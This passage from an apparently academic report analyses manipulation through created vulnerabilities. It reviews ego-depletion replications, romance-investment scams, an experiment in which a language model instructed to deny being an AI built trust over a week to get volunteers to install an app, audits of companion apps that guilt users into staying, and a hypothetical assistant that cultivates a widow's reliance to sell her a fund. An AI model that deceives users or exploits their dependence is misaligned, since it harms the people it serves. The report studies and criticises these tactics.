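Hagger then helped organise a test without this problem. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), 23 laboratories fixed their procedure and analysis in advance and tested 2,141 people. The depleting task was a computer version of the letter-*e* exercise, much like the one in the fourth charity experiment. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.15.

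*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay by a depletion researcher whom the organisers had consulted, objects that they wanted a procedure that was quick and easy to run on a computer. It argues that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so a short task won't produce much of it, just as waking ten minutes early has less effect than losing four hours of sleep. This is a reasonable defence of the general theory, but it helps the theory of compliance much less, because that theory requires a few minutes of questions from a stranger to be enough to deplete someone.

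*Is ego depletion real?* (2018), a review of the arguments on both sides, judged the evidence inconclusive. Kathleen Vohs, one of the three researchers behind the charity experiments, then led a second large test, published in 2021. This time, specialists in the field helped choose the procedures. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06 standard deviations.

If depletion increased people's willingness to agree by that much, a 50 percent chance of agreeing would rise to about 52 percent. The fourth charity experiment found an effect almost twenty times as large, 1.16 standard deviations, among students who had received a favour. The comparison isn't exact, because the large tests measured performance on self-control tasks, not responses to requests. But according to the theory, people comply because their self-control has weakened, and it is hard to see how such a slight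 weakening could increase compliance so much. Small samples most likely exaggerated the charity effects, but testing this would require a compliance experiment on the scale of the 2021 test.

In *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm*, Francis, Milyavskaya and colleagues report that across 12 studies with 754 participants, people reliably said they had less energy and were in a worse mood after depleting tasks than after restful ones. But feeling tired doesn't always change what people choose. In *Does self-control depletion affect risk attitudes?*, Gerhardt, Schildberg-Hörisch and Willrodt (2017) used a depletion task that passed their checks, then asked people to choose between gambles for money. They found no systematic evidence for the changes in risk-taking that three economic models predict. This is some reason to doubt that an evening of tiring questions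 would by itself make Dana more willing to gamble with her savings.

### Is wearing someone down manipulative?

Before these large tests, the philosopher Michael Cholbi based an argument about manipulation on ego depletion, the claim that using willpower makes us less able to govern our later choices. In *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation*, Cholbi (2014) argues that someone who controls the order of our choices can put the one they care about last, when we are most likely to choose as they want. They needn't lie to us or influence our beliefs and desires directly. Cholbi uses the term "ambient manipulation" for designing a setting to encourage certain choices, even if the designer isn't there when we choose.

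Cholbi gives the example of a supermarket shopper who has decided, after weighing everything up, to avoid chocolate and cigarettes. He spends an hour comparing prices, recipes and nutrition labels, then finds both beside the till and buys them, for reasons he would reject if he were rested. Cholbi adds that depletion matters for social justice because it seems to contribute to poverty. Someone whose day demands constant self-control would arrive at the shop with what this report calls a found vulnerability.

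Brooks (2017) argues in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* that depletion doesn't explain why the shopper chooses the chocolate. If depletion makes it harder to will anything, it should make him reluctant to choose. Cholbi answers that depletion produces desires that stop people from recognising and acting on their considered judgement, though Brooks finds the details unclear. Depletion alone doesn't explain why people comply in the charity experiments either, and Fennis and colleagues use the favour or the compliment to explain it.

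Brooks also thinks that Cholbi gives character too small a role. A person with perfect self-command, in Aristotle's sense, has no desire for the cigarettes and would walk past them however tired he was. Someone who habitually gives in to such desires would be acting in character when he bought them. If Brooks is right, the supermarket creates only part of the weakness. It wears down the shopper's resistance for an hour, but he already had the desire that the display exploits when he walked in. The sixth charity experiment gives this some support. It used low-balling on 84 students, and the technique raised donations only among those who had scored low on a self-control questionnaire.

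*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) defends a stronger conclusion, that marketing by ego depletion is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair their judgement. The replications matter to this argument because they test whether ego depletion exists. If it doesn't, the marketer is like someone who spikes a drink with a harmless substance. He may deserve blame for trying, but he hasn't impaired anyone, and a customer who buys does so for some other reason.

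Part of Cholbi's argument still holds despite the failed replications of ego depletion. It requires only that people sometimes become less able to act on their considered judgement, and that someone can arrange for the important choice to come at that moment. Ego depletion was one proposed cause of such a state. Severe tiredness is another, and the failure of short laboratory tasks to show depletion is no evidence that a person decides as well at two in the morning as at noon. If an assistant keeps Dana talking until two and waits until then to bring up the fund, Cholbi's description fits, whether or not willpower is a reserve that runs down. But after the replications, we can't infer that Dana was less able to refuse just because she had answered a lot of questions.

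People can also wear each other down without weakening anyone's self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes continual nagging in its list of manipulative tactics, although the target knows what is going on. The person who finally says yes may be thinking clearly and have decided that agreeing is the easiest way to get some peace. Fennis and colleagues similarly remark that giving in brings immediate relief from a tiring encounter. If people agree for that reason, the questions work by making it more unpleasant to keep refusing, and an easy way to end the conversation should remove most of their effect. The depletion account predicts that a tired person who stayed to hear the request would still find it hard to refuse. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving half the participants a button that ends the conversation politely.

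## Trust and dependence: weaknesses created over days and weeks

Relief fades within minutes and a night's sleep cures most tiredness, so anyone exploiting these states has to ask quickly. Trust and dependence take days or weeks to develop and can last for months. In OPPORTUNISTIC, the assistant has no reason to recommend the fund until the fourth week, when Dana still trusts it.

*Dependence* means relying on a conversational partner in a way that is difficult or painful to stop. It often grows alongside trust, but either can exist without the other. Dana might trust her dentist completely yet hardly mind switching to another. Some people stay for years with a partner they no longer trust, because leaving would hurt more than staying.

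Trust makes a request harder to examine, while dependence makes it harder to refuse. Suppose that a month ago Dana thought the fund was bad and expected to lose nothing by saying no, so she would have refused to buy it. If trust in the assistant then convinces her that the fund is good, she buys it for that reason. If dependence instead makes her expect to lose more by refusing than by buying, she buys a fund she still thinks is bad, perhaps because she is afraid the assistant will be colder to her if she doesn't. Seeing the fund's fees might change her mind in the first case but probably not in the second.

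### How the bond forms

People grow close by telling each other private things. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, bonds with AI systems can also develop through repeated disclosure, familiar routines and the expectation of a supportive reply. Once Dana has described her husband's last weeks to the assistant, she may not want to go through it again with a new listener, which makes the assistant harder to give up.

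Disclosure also reveals weaknesses. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that within the first few conversations, his team had to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, most of which a new friend might also ask about.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies fifty years of research on close relationships to chatbots and concludes that they can respond in ways people find supportive, which gives people a feeling of connection. According to *AI in Psychotherapy*, personalised answers also make users feel known, and constant availability makes the system seem reliable.

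Feeling known by a human friend is a fair reason to take the friend's advice, because a friend who understands Dana's circumstances and wishes her well will usually advise her better than a stranger would. The assistant also has information about her circumstances, but that is not evidence that the fund is good or that the assistant's owner has nothing to gain from the sale.

Constant availability may also change how other people seem by comparison. Dana's sister is asleep at eleven at night, has troubles of her own and sometimes says the wrong thing. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes interviews with 21 users of the companion app Replika, in which constant availability was one of the main themes. It also raises the possibility that users will find AI companions more attentive than real people and lose interest in human company. That is plausible, but 21 interviews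 can't show how often it happens.

According to *power-dependence theory* in sociology, isolation matters because the more someone depends on another person for something, such as company, the more power that person has over them. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* illustrates this with two friends, one of whom wants to go to a concert while the other would rather stay at home. The fewer other friends the reluctant one has, the more likely he is to go. Similarly, Dana would find it easier to refuse the assistant if she also had her sister and a bereavement group to talk to.

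Isolation affects both parts of the sum. With nobody else to talk to, Dana has more to lose by refusing, so C rises. Nobody asks her what the fund charges either, so V stays too high. The assistant can isolate her without turning her against her sister, just by filling the evenings when she would have rung her.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from interviews and surveys, and that the few long randomised trials point to effects that vary with the user and the kind of use. Evidence that bonds lead to purchases has a similar weakness. *Loneliness to consumption intention* cites research that links one-sided bonds with media figures, virtual characters and chatbots to loyalty and an intention to buy. But liking a product may lead someone both to grow attached to it and to want to spend money on it, without the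 attachment causing the spending.

### Romance-investment fraud

Romance-investment fraud is another name for the romance-baiting scam that Gressel and colleagues studied. The FBI describes the same slow build-up of trust before the pitch, according to Fortune (2024). Losses from the scam are hard to isolate because victims could reasonably report it as either romance or investment fraud, and many investment frauds involve no romance. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses for 2025 at $929 million for confidence and romance fraud and $8.6 billion for investment fraud. FOX 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* puts losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion.

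In an older kind of romance scam, the supposed lover asks for money, often to deal with an emergency such as a hospital bill. In the newer kind, the scammer steers the victim to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits and later blocks withdrawals, as *Human‐supervised LLM triage of pig butchering complaints* explains. Because this victim thinks she is making money for herself rather than giving it away, the scammer relies more on her trust in his judgement and less on her fear of losing him.

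She may even test the investment by trying a small withdrawal before risking more. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers often let victims withdraw some of their early winnings. The scammers use these withdrawals to make the investment look genuine to someone careful enough to check.

Victims can remain deceived for a long time. NBC Miami reports that the FBI contacted roughly 4,323 victims, 76 percent of whom did not know they were being scammed. The figure for all victims may be lower, because the FBI was trying to reach people while the fraud was still going on, and people who see through a scam usually stop paying. It still suggests that most of the people contacted thought the deal was good, rather than knowingly accepting a bad one to keep a relationship. The programme has since notified more than 8,000 victims, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S.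 Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

Fear of losing the relationship seems to matter more when victims begin to doubt. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, reviewed 50 studies of how romance scammers work. Most of the scams lasted several months, and a few lasted years. The scammers overwhelm their targets with affection, ask them to keep the relationship secret and sometimes demand that they account for their time. The first request for money is often small, another use of the foot-in-the-door technique.

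If a victim questions a request, scammers often go back to building trust. They may also say that someone who really loved them would pay, stop replying for a while, or threaten to end the relationship. These tactics make refusing more painful without making the investment look any better. Scammers can therefore alternate for months between building trust and exploiting it, and a threat to leave may work only because of the affection that came before it.

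Some scammers continue after the victim has found them out. They admit the fraud, claim they fell in love along the way, and start asking for money again. According to *Romance Scams*, most victims in one interview study found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Most also found it hard to separate the criminal from the person he had pretended to be. Such a victim might pay again even if she believes little of what the scammer tells her.

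Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan's review shows what scammers do but can't show how much each tactic adds, because there is no comparison group and people who stopped replying in the first week seldom appear in such studies. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers look for signs of loneliness, eagerness for connection and low scepticism, and drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts. The people who remain when the request comes were therefore probably easier to persuade than average from the start. Their compliance reflects vulnerabilities they already had as well as the trust that the workers created.

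### A week of texting, then a request

An experiment can reduce the selection problem by giving every participant the same treatment. The texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes close to a full test of the two-stage pattern because it includes a week of building a relationship, followed by a request.

The researchers told volunteers, most of them from a university community and its networks, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted on WhatsApp with two partners, a human operator and a language model, for at least 15 minutes a day each. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. The model had instructions to deny being an AI. Its software added typing errors and delays, broke long messages into short ones, and kept daily summaries so the model could refer to earlier conversations.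 On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Volunteers then filled in three questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the partners were equally trusted). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, and was not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076). So the volunteers felt closer to the model and installed its app more often, even though they didn't clearly think it was more dependable.

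The compliance rates of 46 and 18 percent correspond to about ten and four volunteers. Each volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If only three of them did, it gives p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the tool. The human operators had six hours of training and texted as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat, so the experiment may underestimate what human scammers can do.

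The main limitation of this evidence for the two-stage pattern is still that no partner asked without first building trust. If about 18 percent of people would install an app for a stranger, the human operators' week of friendliness did almost nothing to increase installs.

The request was also harmless, for good ethical reasons. Installing an app takes a minute and is easy to undo, and Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates do not predict financial losses. The rates are evidence that a model can use a week's conversation to obtain a small favour, but it is unknown whether the same volunteers would have risked their savings.

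### Asking people not to leave

A companion app can make a request of its own by asking the user to stay, even if it isn't selling anything. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies what happens when people try to end a conversation.

In three collections of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell from the user, and the share passed half in some of the longest exchanges. People who have the longest conversations are therefore the most likely to give an app a chance to object to their leaving.

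The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a mental health app owned by a public benefit corporation, never used one. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described the companion holding the user back.

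The audit shows that the five apps use these tactics after four exchanges, before much of a bond could have formed. It doesn't show how often a typical user meets them, because it recorded the apps' real replies to fake users, and actual users may say goodbye after much longer or more personal conversations.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The participants then said goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. They could end the conversation at once with a prominent button or continue for up to ten minutes.

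| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

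All six groups had the same 15 minutes of conversation first, so the differences come from the final message. The experiment therefore tests the exploiting request while holding the setup constant. Every tactic kept people longer than the plain goodbye did, even though they could end the conversation with a button. An easy way out therefore doesn't remove the effect, and people didn't give in only because refusing was tedious.

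The participants' ratings suggest that Jessie's promise of one more thing kept them in the conversation by making them curious, and that the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment explained none of the extra time or messages. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely, as they might have answered someone who was upset.

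When Jessie says there is one more thing, the same message creates an information gap and exploits it, so this kind of curiosity needs no weeks of preparation. Guilt might depend more on an existing relationship, and it had no measurable effect here. De Freitas and colleagues had expected no effect, because a single short conversation may not make anyone feel responsible for a chatbot. Jessie's claim to exist only for the user was the weakest of the five tactics, but it might work much better on Dana, who has talked to her assistant every evening for three weeks.

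A further experiment varied the length of the first stage by having 1,160 people talk to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. They then received either a neutral farewell or the promise of one more thing. The promise kept people longer in both cases, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that more conversation always makes a later request more effective. But ten extra minutes add little to a relationship, and the researchers tested the tactic that depends least on having one. Trying the guilt tactic after a month of daily use would be a fairer test of dependence.

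In the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested for harm to the company by showing 1,137 people an exchange with a companion from a fictional company. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after it said that it existed only for the user. Those two replies also made people more willing to criticise the company to others and to say that it deserved to be sued.

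The promise of one more thing scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, and was not significantly worse on the other measures. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind enough to want to leave. If real customers react the same way, complaints and cancellations will discourage companies from using the crude tactics, but not the one that kept people longest. However, participants were reporting intentions about an imaginary app, and a user who meets the same hook every night might lose patience with it.

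### Attachment, addiction and ordinary closeness

One volunteer in the texting experiment described the model's company as "almost addictive". People often talk about chatbots this way, and some researchers have proposed "ChatGPT addiction" as a condition. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object that there is too little evidence that users suffer harm or can no longer function normally. A person can use a chatbot every day and look forward to it without being addicted.

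Part of the problem is how researchers measure dependence. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from older ones about smartphones, social media or the internet. Some include questions about craving and withdrawal that may not separate emotional need from practical usefulness. Others measure closeness rather than dependence. The research also lacks a common theory. Among six studies of emotional dependence in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, one applies a theory of love to ChatGPT users and another draws on a model of behavioural addiction.

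*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* proposes defining trust as an expectation about the system, reliance as a decision to hand it a task or a judgement, and attachment as emotional closeness. It reserves "dependence" for cases where the person has lost some control over their use or suffers harm in daily life. By that definition, Dana may not be dependent. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when people lose a companion AI, says that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on such systems as a clinical disorder.

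Researchers disagree about attachment too. John Bowlby developed the classical theory to explain infants' ties to their carers. In it, an attachment figure comforts a person in distress and gives them the security to explore, and the person seeks the figure out and suffers when they are apart. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars think research on AI has drifted away from this definition, while others find the same behaviour in users of some AI applications. Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell studies, is among the latter. In an article that Harvard summarises, he argues that attachment theory is the right framework for explaining relationships with AI companions.

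Dana seeks out the assistant when she is sad and gets distressed when it is down for an evening, which fits part of the classical description. It is less clear whether talking to it gives her the confidence to face the rest of her life. If it did, she would probably call her sister more often.

These criticisms weaken any claim that Dana can't stop talking to the assistant or that she couldn't refuse the fund. They also cast doubt on estimates of how many people are dependent on AI, since a questionnaire that measures closeness will count happy users as dependent. A company accused of exploiting an addiction could reasonably reply that nobody has shown the addiction existed.

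But a two-stage pattern can work without addiction. The volunteers who installed the model's app had known the model for a week, and people stayed to hear Jessie's last message after as little as five minutes. Most of the fraud victims the FBI contacted believed they were making a good investment. Trust alone can lead someone to accept a bad offer if it stops them from checking.

There is also some evidence of dependence in the weaker sense, meaning reliance that is painful to give up. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not be a diagnosable condition. The posts show that losing part of a companion can be painful enough that some users might pay to avoid it. They don't show how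 common the reaction was, because people who post about such a change are likely to be the ones who minded most.

The requests such users would agree to probably depend on why the loss would hurt. Someone who needs an assistant for work may accept a price rise but has no reason to follow its advice about savings, while someone who needs it for comfort may find it hard to turn down any of its requests. A questionnaire that combines both kinds of need in one score can't distinguish these users. Experiments could do so by asking both groups for the same favour, sometimes from the company and sometimes from the companion.

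## Whether manipulation as the exploiting of vulnerabilities covers created ones

Many philosophers think manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Their usual examples, such as common errors of reasoning or a teenager's low mood, are weaknesses the target already has. But Dana agrees to buy the fund in the fourth week because the assistant has led her to rely on it. It isn't obvious that theories built on the usual examples apply to her case.

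### Three definitions

Joel Rudinow gave one of the earliest definitions in 1978. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, one person tries to manipulate another if and only if he tries to influence the other's behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". Rudinow then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness he expects will stop the target from resisting, so the final definition has two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Because the weakness need only be supposed, a salesman who flatters a customer he wrongly believes is vain has still tried to manipulate him.

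Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum published two versions of their view in 2019. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. *Online Manipulation* says that, strictly speaking, only the hiddenness is necessary. It describes exploiting vulnerabilities as the way manipulators impose a hidden influence, and says targeting makes that influence more effective and more worrying.

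*Online Manipulation* adds that manipulation has to affect how the target decides, but needn't change what the target does. On this view, the assistant could manipulate Dana into buying a fund even if she would have bought it without the three weeks of comfort.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks all such definitions fail, and treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*. A cluster concept has a set of criteria, none of them necessary, and the more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical example. Cohen lists ten for manipulation, and exploiting a psychological vulnerability is one. Others include the kind and strength of the intention, and whether the influencer gets "into the target's head". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list also includes lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. The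 metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the criteria. On this account, no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

### The argument that created weaknesses count

On a definition like the one in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the case for including created weaknesses is short:

1. Someone manipulates a person if they intentionally and covertly influence the person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides.
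2. To exploit a weakness is to use it in a certain way, so this condition concerns the moment of use.
3. Nothing in the definition limits how the person came to have the weakness.
4. In the fourth week Dana has such a weakness, because she accepts the assistant's advice about money without checking it.
5. The assistant intentionally and covertly uses this weakness to sell her the fund.
6. Therefore the assistant manipulates Dana, whether or not it created the weakness.

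A burglar who climbs in through an unlocked window is still a burglar if he unlocked it himself that afternoon while visiting as a guest.

A critic could reply to the third premise that a definition can assume something without stating it. But the wider discussion in *Online Manipulation* suggests that the paper doesn't assume an earlier origin. Susser and colleagues say that individual vulnerabilities may result from a person's history, circumstances, personality, habits or practices, and Dana's history includes the last three weeks.

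Standard examples of manipulation also support including created vulnerabilities. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) describes a manipulator who does someone a small favour only so that the recipient will feel bound to return a much larger one. Another ignores her target to make him seek her out, and a third repeats herself until her target stops paying attention, then abruptly changes course. Each manipulator produces the state she then uses, so a definition that left out created weaknesses would have trouble with all three cases.

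The fourth premise is more open to doubt, because trusting someone who has been kind and helpful for three weeks is hardly a defect of reasoning. But Susser and colleagues use "vulnerability" very broadly. They say that deception exploits the target's lack of perfect information, which they count as a vulnerability. If ordinary ignorance counts, so does Dana's unchecked trust, even if it was reasonable for her to develop it.

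The argument therefore holds for the request in PLANNED and OPPORTUNISTIC. It also holds for the request in FOUND, but it does not settle whether creating the weakness makes using it worse.

### Can one target a weakness that isn't there yet?

The word "targeting" may seem to imply that the weakness must already exist. On the first evening, Dana has no reliance for the assistant to target.

But the assistant only has to aim at Dana's reliance when it makes the request, and by then the reliance exists. Susser and colleagues also use "targeted" mainly to mean fitted to one individual, unlike a television advertisement that plays on weaknesses almost everyone shares. Dana's reliance on this particular assistant is highly individual. The assistant also has to guess less than in FOUND, where it must infer from one evening's conversation that she will trust anyone who is kind to her. In this case,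 it has watched her trust grow over three weeks.

Online sellers already use a related two-step method, which Susser and colleagues describe and Ryan Calo calls "disclosure ratcheting". A company nudges people into revealing more about themselves than they intended, then uses that information to design better nudges. The first nudge reveals a weakness rather than creating one, but the method shows that an influencer can start targeting someone before knowing which weakness to exploit.

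### Is the comfort itself manipulation?

So far, the argument for coverage applies only to the request, not to the comfort. If manipulation requires exploiting a weakness, and Dana's reliance doesn't exist on the first evening, the assistant in PLANNED seems to manipulate her only in the minute when it makes the request, and not during the three weeks before.

One could accept this and treat the comfort as preparation for manipulation. Someone who buys a crowbar to break into a house hasn't yet burgled it. But suppose a regulator shuts the assistant down in the third week, before it has mentioned the fund. Then nobody has manipulated Dana, even though a company spent three weeks working on her under false pretences.

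An example of Rudinow's makes that answer look too narrow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist realises he is pretending, but her hospital's rules oblige her to do as the officer asks. The man seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer, by putting her in a position she wasn't in before. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle reads Rudinow as saying that manipulation involves manoeuvring a person into a situation where she has very few options. On that reading, the manoeuvring is part of the manipulation. The comparison with Dana is imperfect, because the man narrows the psychiatrist's options without weakening her judgement.

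A better answer uses the idea of a *manipulative practice*, which Susser and colleagues define as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They introduce it because it is often impossible to find out whether a particular attempt succeeded. A single strategy can also contain many messages. In PLANNED the strategy runs from the first kind message to the sale, so the comfort is part of a manipulative practice even if it exploits nothing. In OPPORTUNISTIC there is no such strategy during the first three weeks. The drawback is that one of two identical messages can be part of a manipulative practice while the other is not, because of a plan that appears in neither.

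### The susceptibility regress

Someone might argue that the comfort does exploit a weakness, namely the loneliness that led Dana to rely on the assistant.

This reasoning applies to every setup move. A person can be talked into a new weakness only if they are already susceptible to talk in some way. If an earlier conversation produced that susceptibility, it must have used a still earlier susceptibility, and so on back to one that no conversation created, such as the need for company that everyone has. Every created vulnerability would then depend on one that already existed, and every successful setup move would itself exploit a vulnerability.

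If using a susceptibility is enough for exploitation, ordinary kindness counts as exploitation too. Cohen argues against a rival definition by the philosopher Moti Gorin with the example of patting a colleague on the shoulder to encourage her at a difficult moment, which nobody would call manipulation. The pat works because she is discouraged. A bereavement volunteer who sits with Dana on Thursday evenings also gets through to her because she is lonely, so the volunteer would be exploiting her too.

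It helps to define exploitation as taking unfair or wrongful advantage, which the volunteer doesn't do. But then we must decide whether someone has acted unfairly before we can call the act manipulation. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants to avoid this. He prefers to use "manipulation" and "exploitation" for facts we can establish without a moral verdict, so that those facts can be reasons for the verdict. But if exploiting just means using, as it might for Wood, the regress returns.

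A more promising reply is that it matters what the speaker uses the susceptibility for. The volunteer meets Dana's need for company and asks for nothing that would harm her, while the assistant in PLANNED meets the same need in order to sell her a bad fund.

The requirement of hiddenness separates the two cases more cleanly. If Dana learned exactly why the volunteer comes, nothing between them would need to change. It also doesn't matter that a customer smiles at a clerk partly to get better service, because clerks know that customers do this. In PLANNED, the plan works only if the assistant hides the purpose of its kindness. The full definition therefore covers the assistant's comfort but not the volunteer's. But it now separates manipulation from kindness mainly by the hidden purpose, and the vulnerability condition adds little. That fits the version in *Online Manipulation*, where hiddenness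 is the only strictly necessary condition.

Cohen can accept much more of the regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social encounter goes smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. On his view, calling some comfort slightly manipulative does not criticize the person who gives it, but calling the assistant's comfort manipulative is not much of a criticism either.

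### The hidden link

Dana can read every message the assistant has sent her. She knows that it comforted her for three weeks and is now recommending a fund. Even if it also tells her that its owner earns a commission, she may not notice that she is saying yes because of the comfort. Anyone who thinks that manipulation must be hidden will find it hard to say what is hidden here.

In PLANNED, the purpose of the comfort is hidden. Even if Dana were told about the commission in the fourth week, she still wouldn't know that the sale was the reason for the comfort. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case. You love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink, without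 knowing that your friends posted them to influence you. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though it led you to a better decision. But they say that friends who openly parade martinis in front of you aren't manipulating you, because you can take their efforts into account.

OPPORTUNISTIC is a harder case. The assistant had no secret purpose in comforting her, and if it discloses the commission, she is unaware only of the link between the comfort and her agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a general version of this problem when he asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work.

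Susser and colleagues answer that an influence needn't be hidden just because people don't fully understand it. People never know everything that affects them, so they rely on assumptions that are usually right. Smokers, for example, can tell roughly why cigarette packs carry warning pictures. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking, the usual assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

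Dana usually assumes that someone who has been good to her recommends a fund because it would be good for her. That assumption misleads her as long as the commission is secret. Once she knows about it, she understands the assistant's position about as well as a smoker understands the warnings. She lacks insight into her own mind, but so does the smoker. Susser and colleagues also require the hiding to be intentional, and nobody arranged for Dana to overlook the link. So on their view, the request in OPPORTUNISTIC probably isn't manipulation if the assistant discloses the commission, even though it succeeds because of a vulnerability the assistant created. This gap comes from requiring manipulation to be hidden, and it would exist even if someone else had created the vulnerability.

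Alan Strudler's test would close part of the gap. He thinks a person is manipulated whenever someone changes their behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If the assistant told Dana that she was probably inclined to agree because of their evenings together, and she then changed her mind, the influence had worked only because she didn't know about the link. Strudler's description would then fit.

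But she might see the link and buy the fund anyway. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that manipulation can be fully transparent. In one of his examples, a mother reminds her daughter of the hardship of raising her, to influence a trivial decision that is none of her business. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and still gives in. Susser and colleagues would say that the daughter either couldn't resist, in which case her mother coerced her, or could resist and acted on a bad reason. Cohen has a good answer to the claim about coercion. If it were true, a husband who gave in to open seduction could excuse his adultery by claiming coercion, which is absurd. But the daughter may still have knowingly acted on a bad reason, and whether to call that manipulation may be largely a choice about how to use the word.

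Rudinow's definition doesn't require anything to be hidden, so the request in OPPORTUNISTIC counts as manipulation because it plays on a weakness. It is less clear that the assistant also deceives Dana by not mentioning the link. Cohen cites James Mahon's distinction between deceiving people and keeping them in ignorance by preventing them from learning something true. He also cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. An assistant acting as Dana's financial adviser plausibly has such an obligation, but a companion that chats with her in the evenings may not.

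### Theories that don't mention vulnerabilities

Some theories define manipulation without any reference to a weakness, so the question of where the weakness came from doesn't arise for them.

In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, Noggle (2026) discusses a theory he defended in a 2025 book, that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement.

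In PLANNED, the assistant leads Dana to believe falsely, from the first evening, that it is kind to her for her own sake. The comfort is therefore already manipulation before she relies on the assistant, whether or not she ever buys anything. In OPPORTUNISTIC, her trust is not mistaken during the first three weeks. It becomes mistaken when the assistant gets her to extend it to a product the assistant has a private reason to promote.

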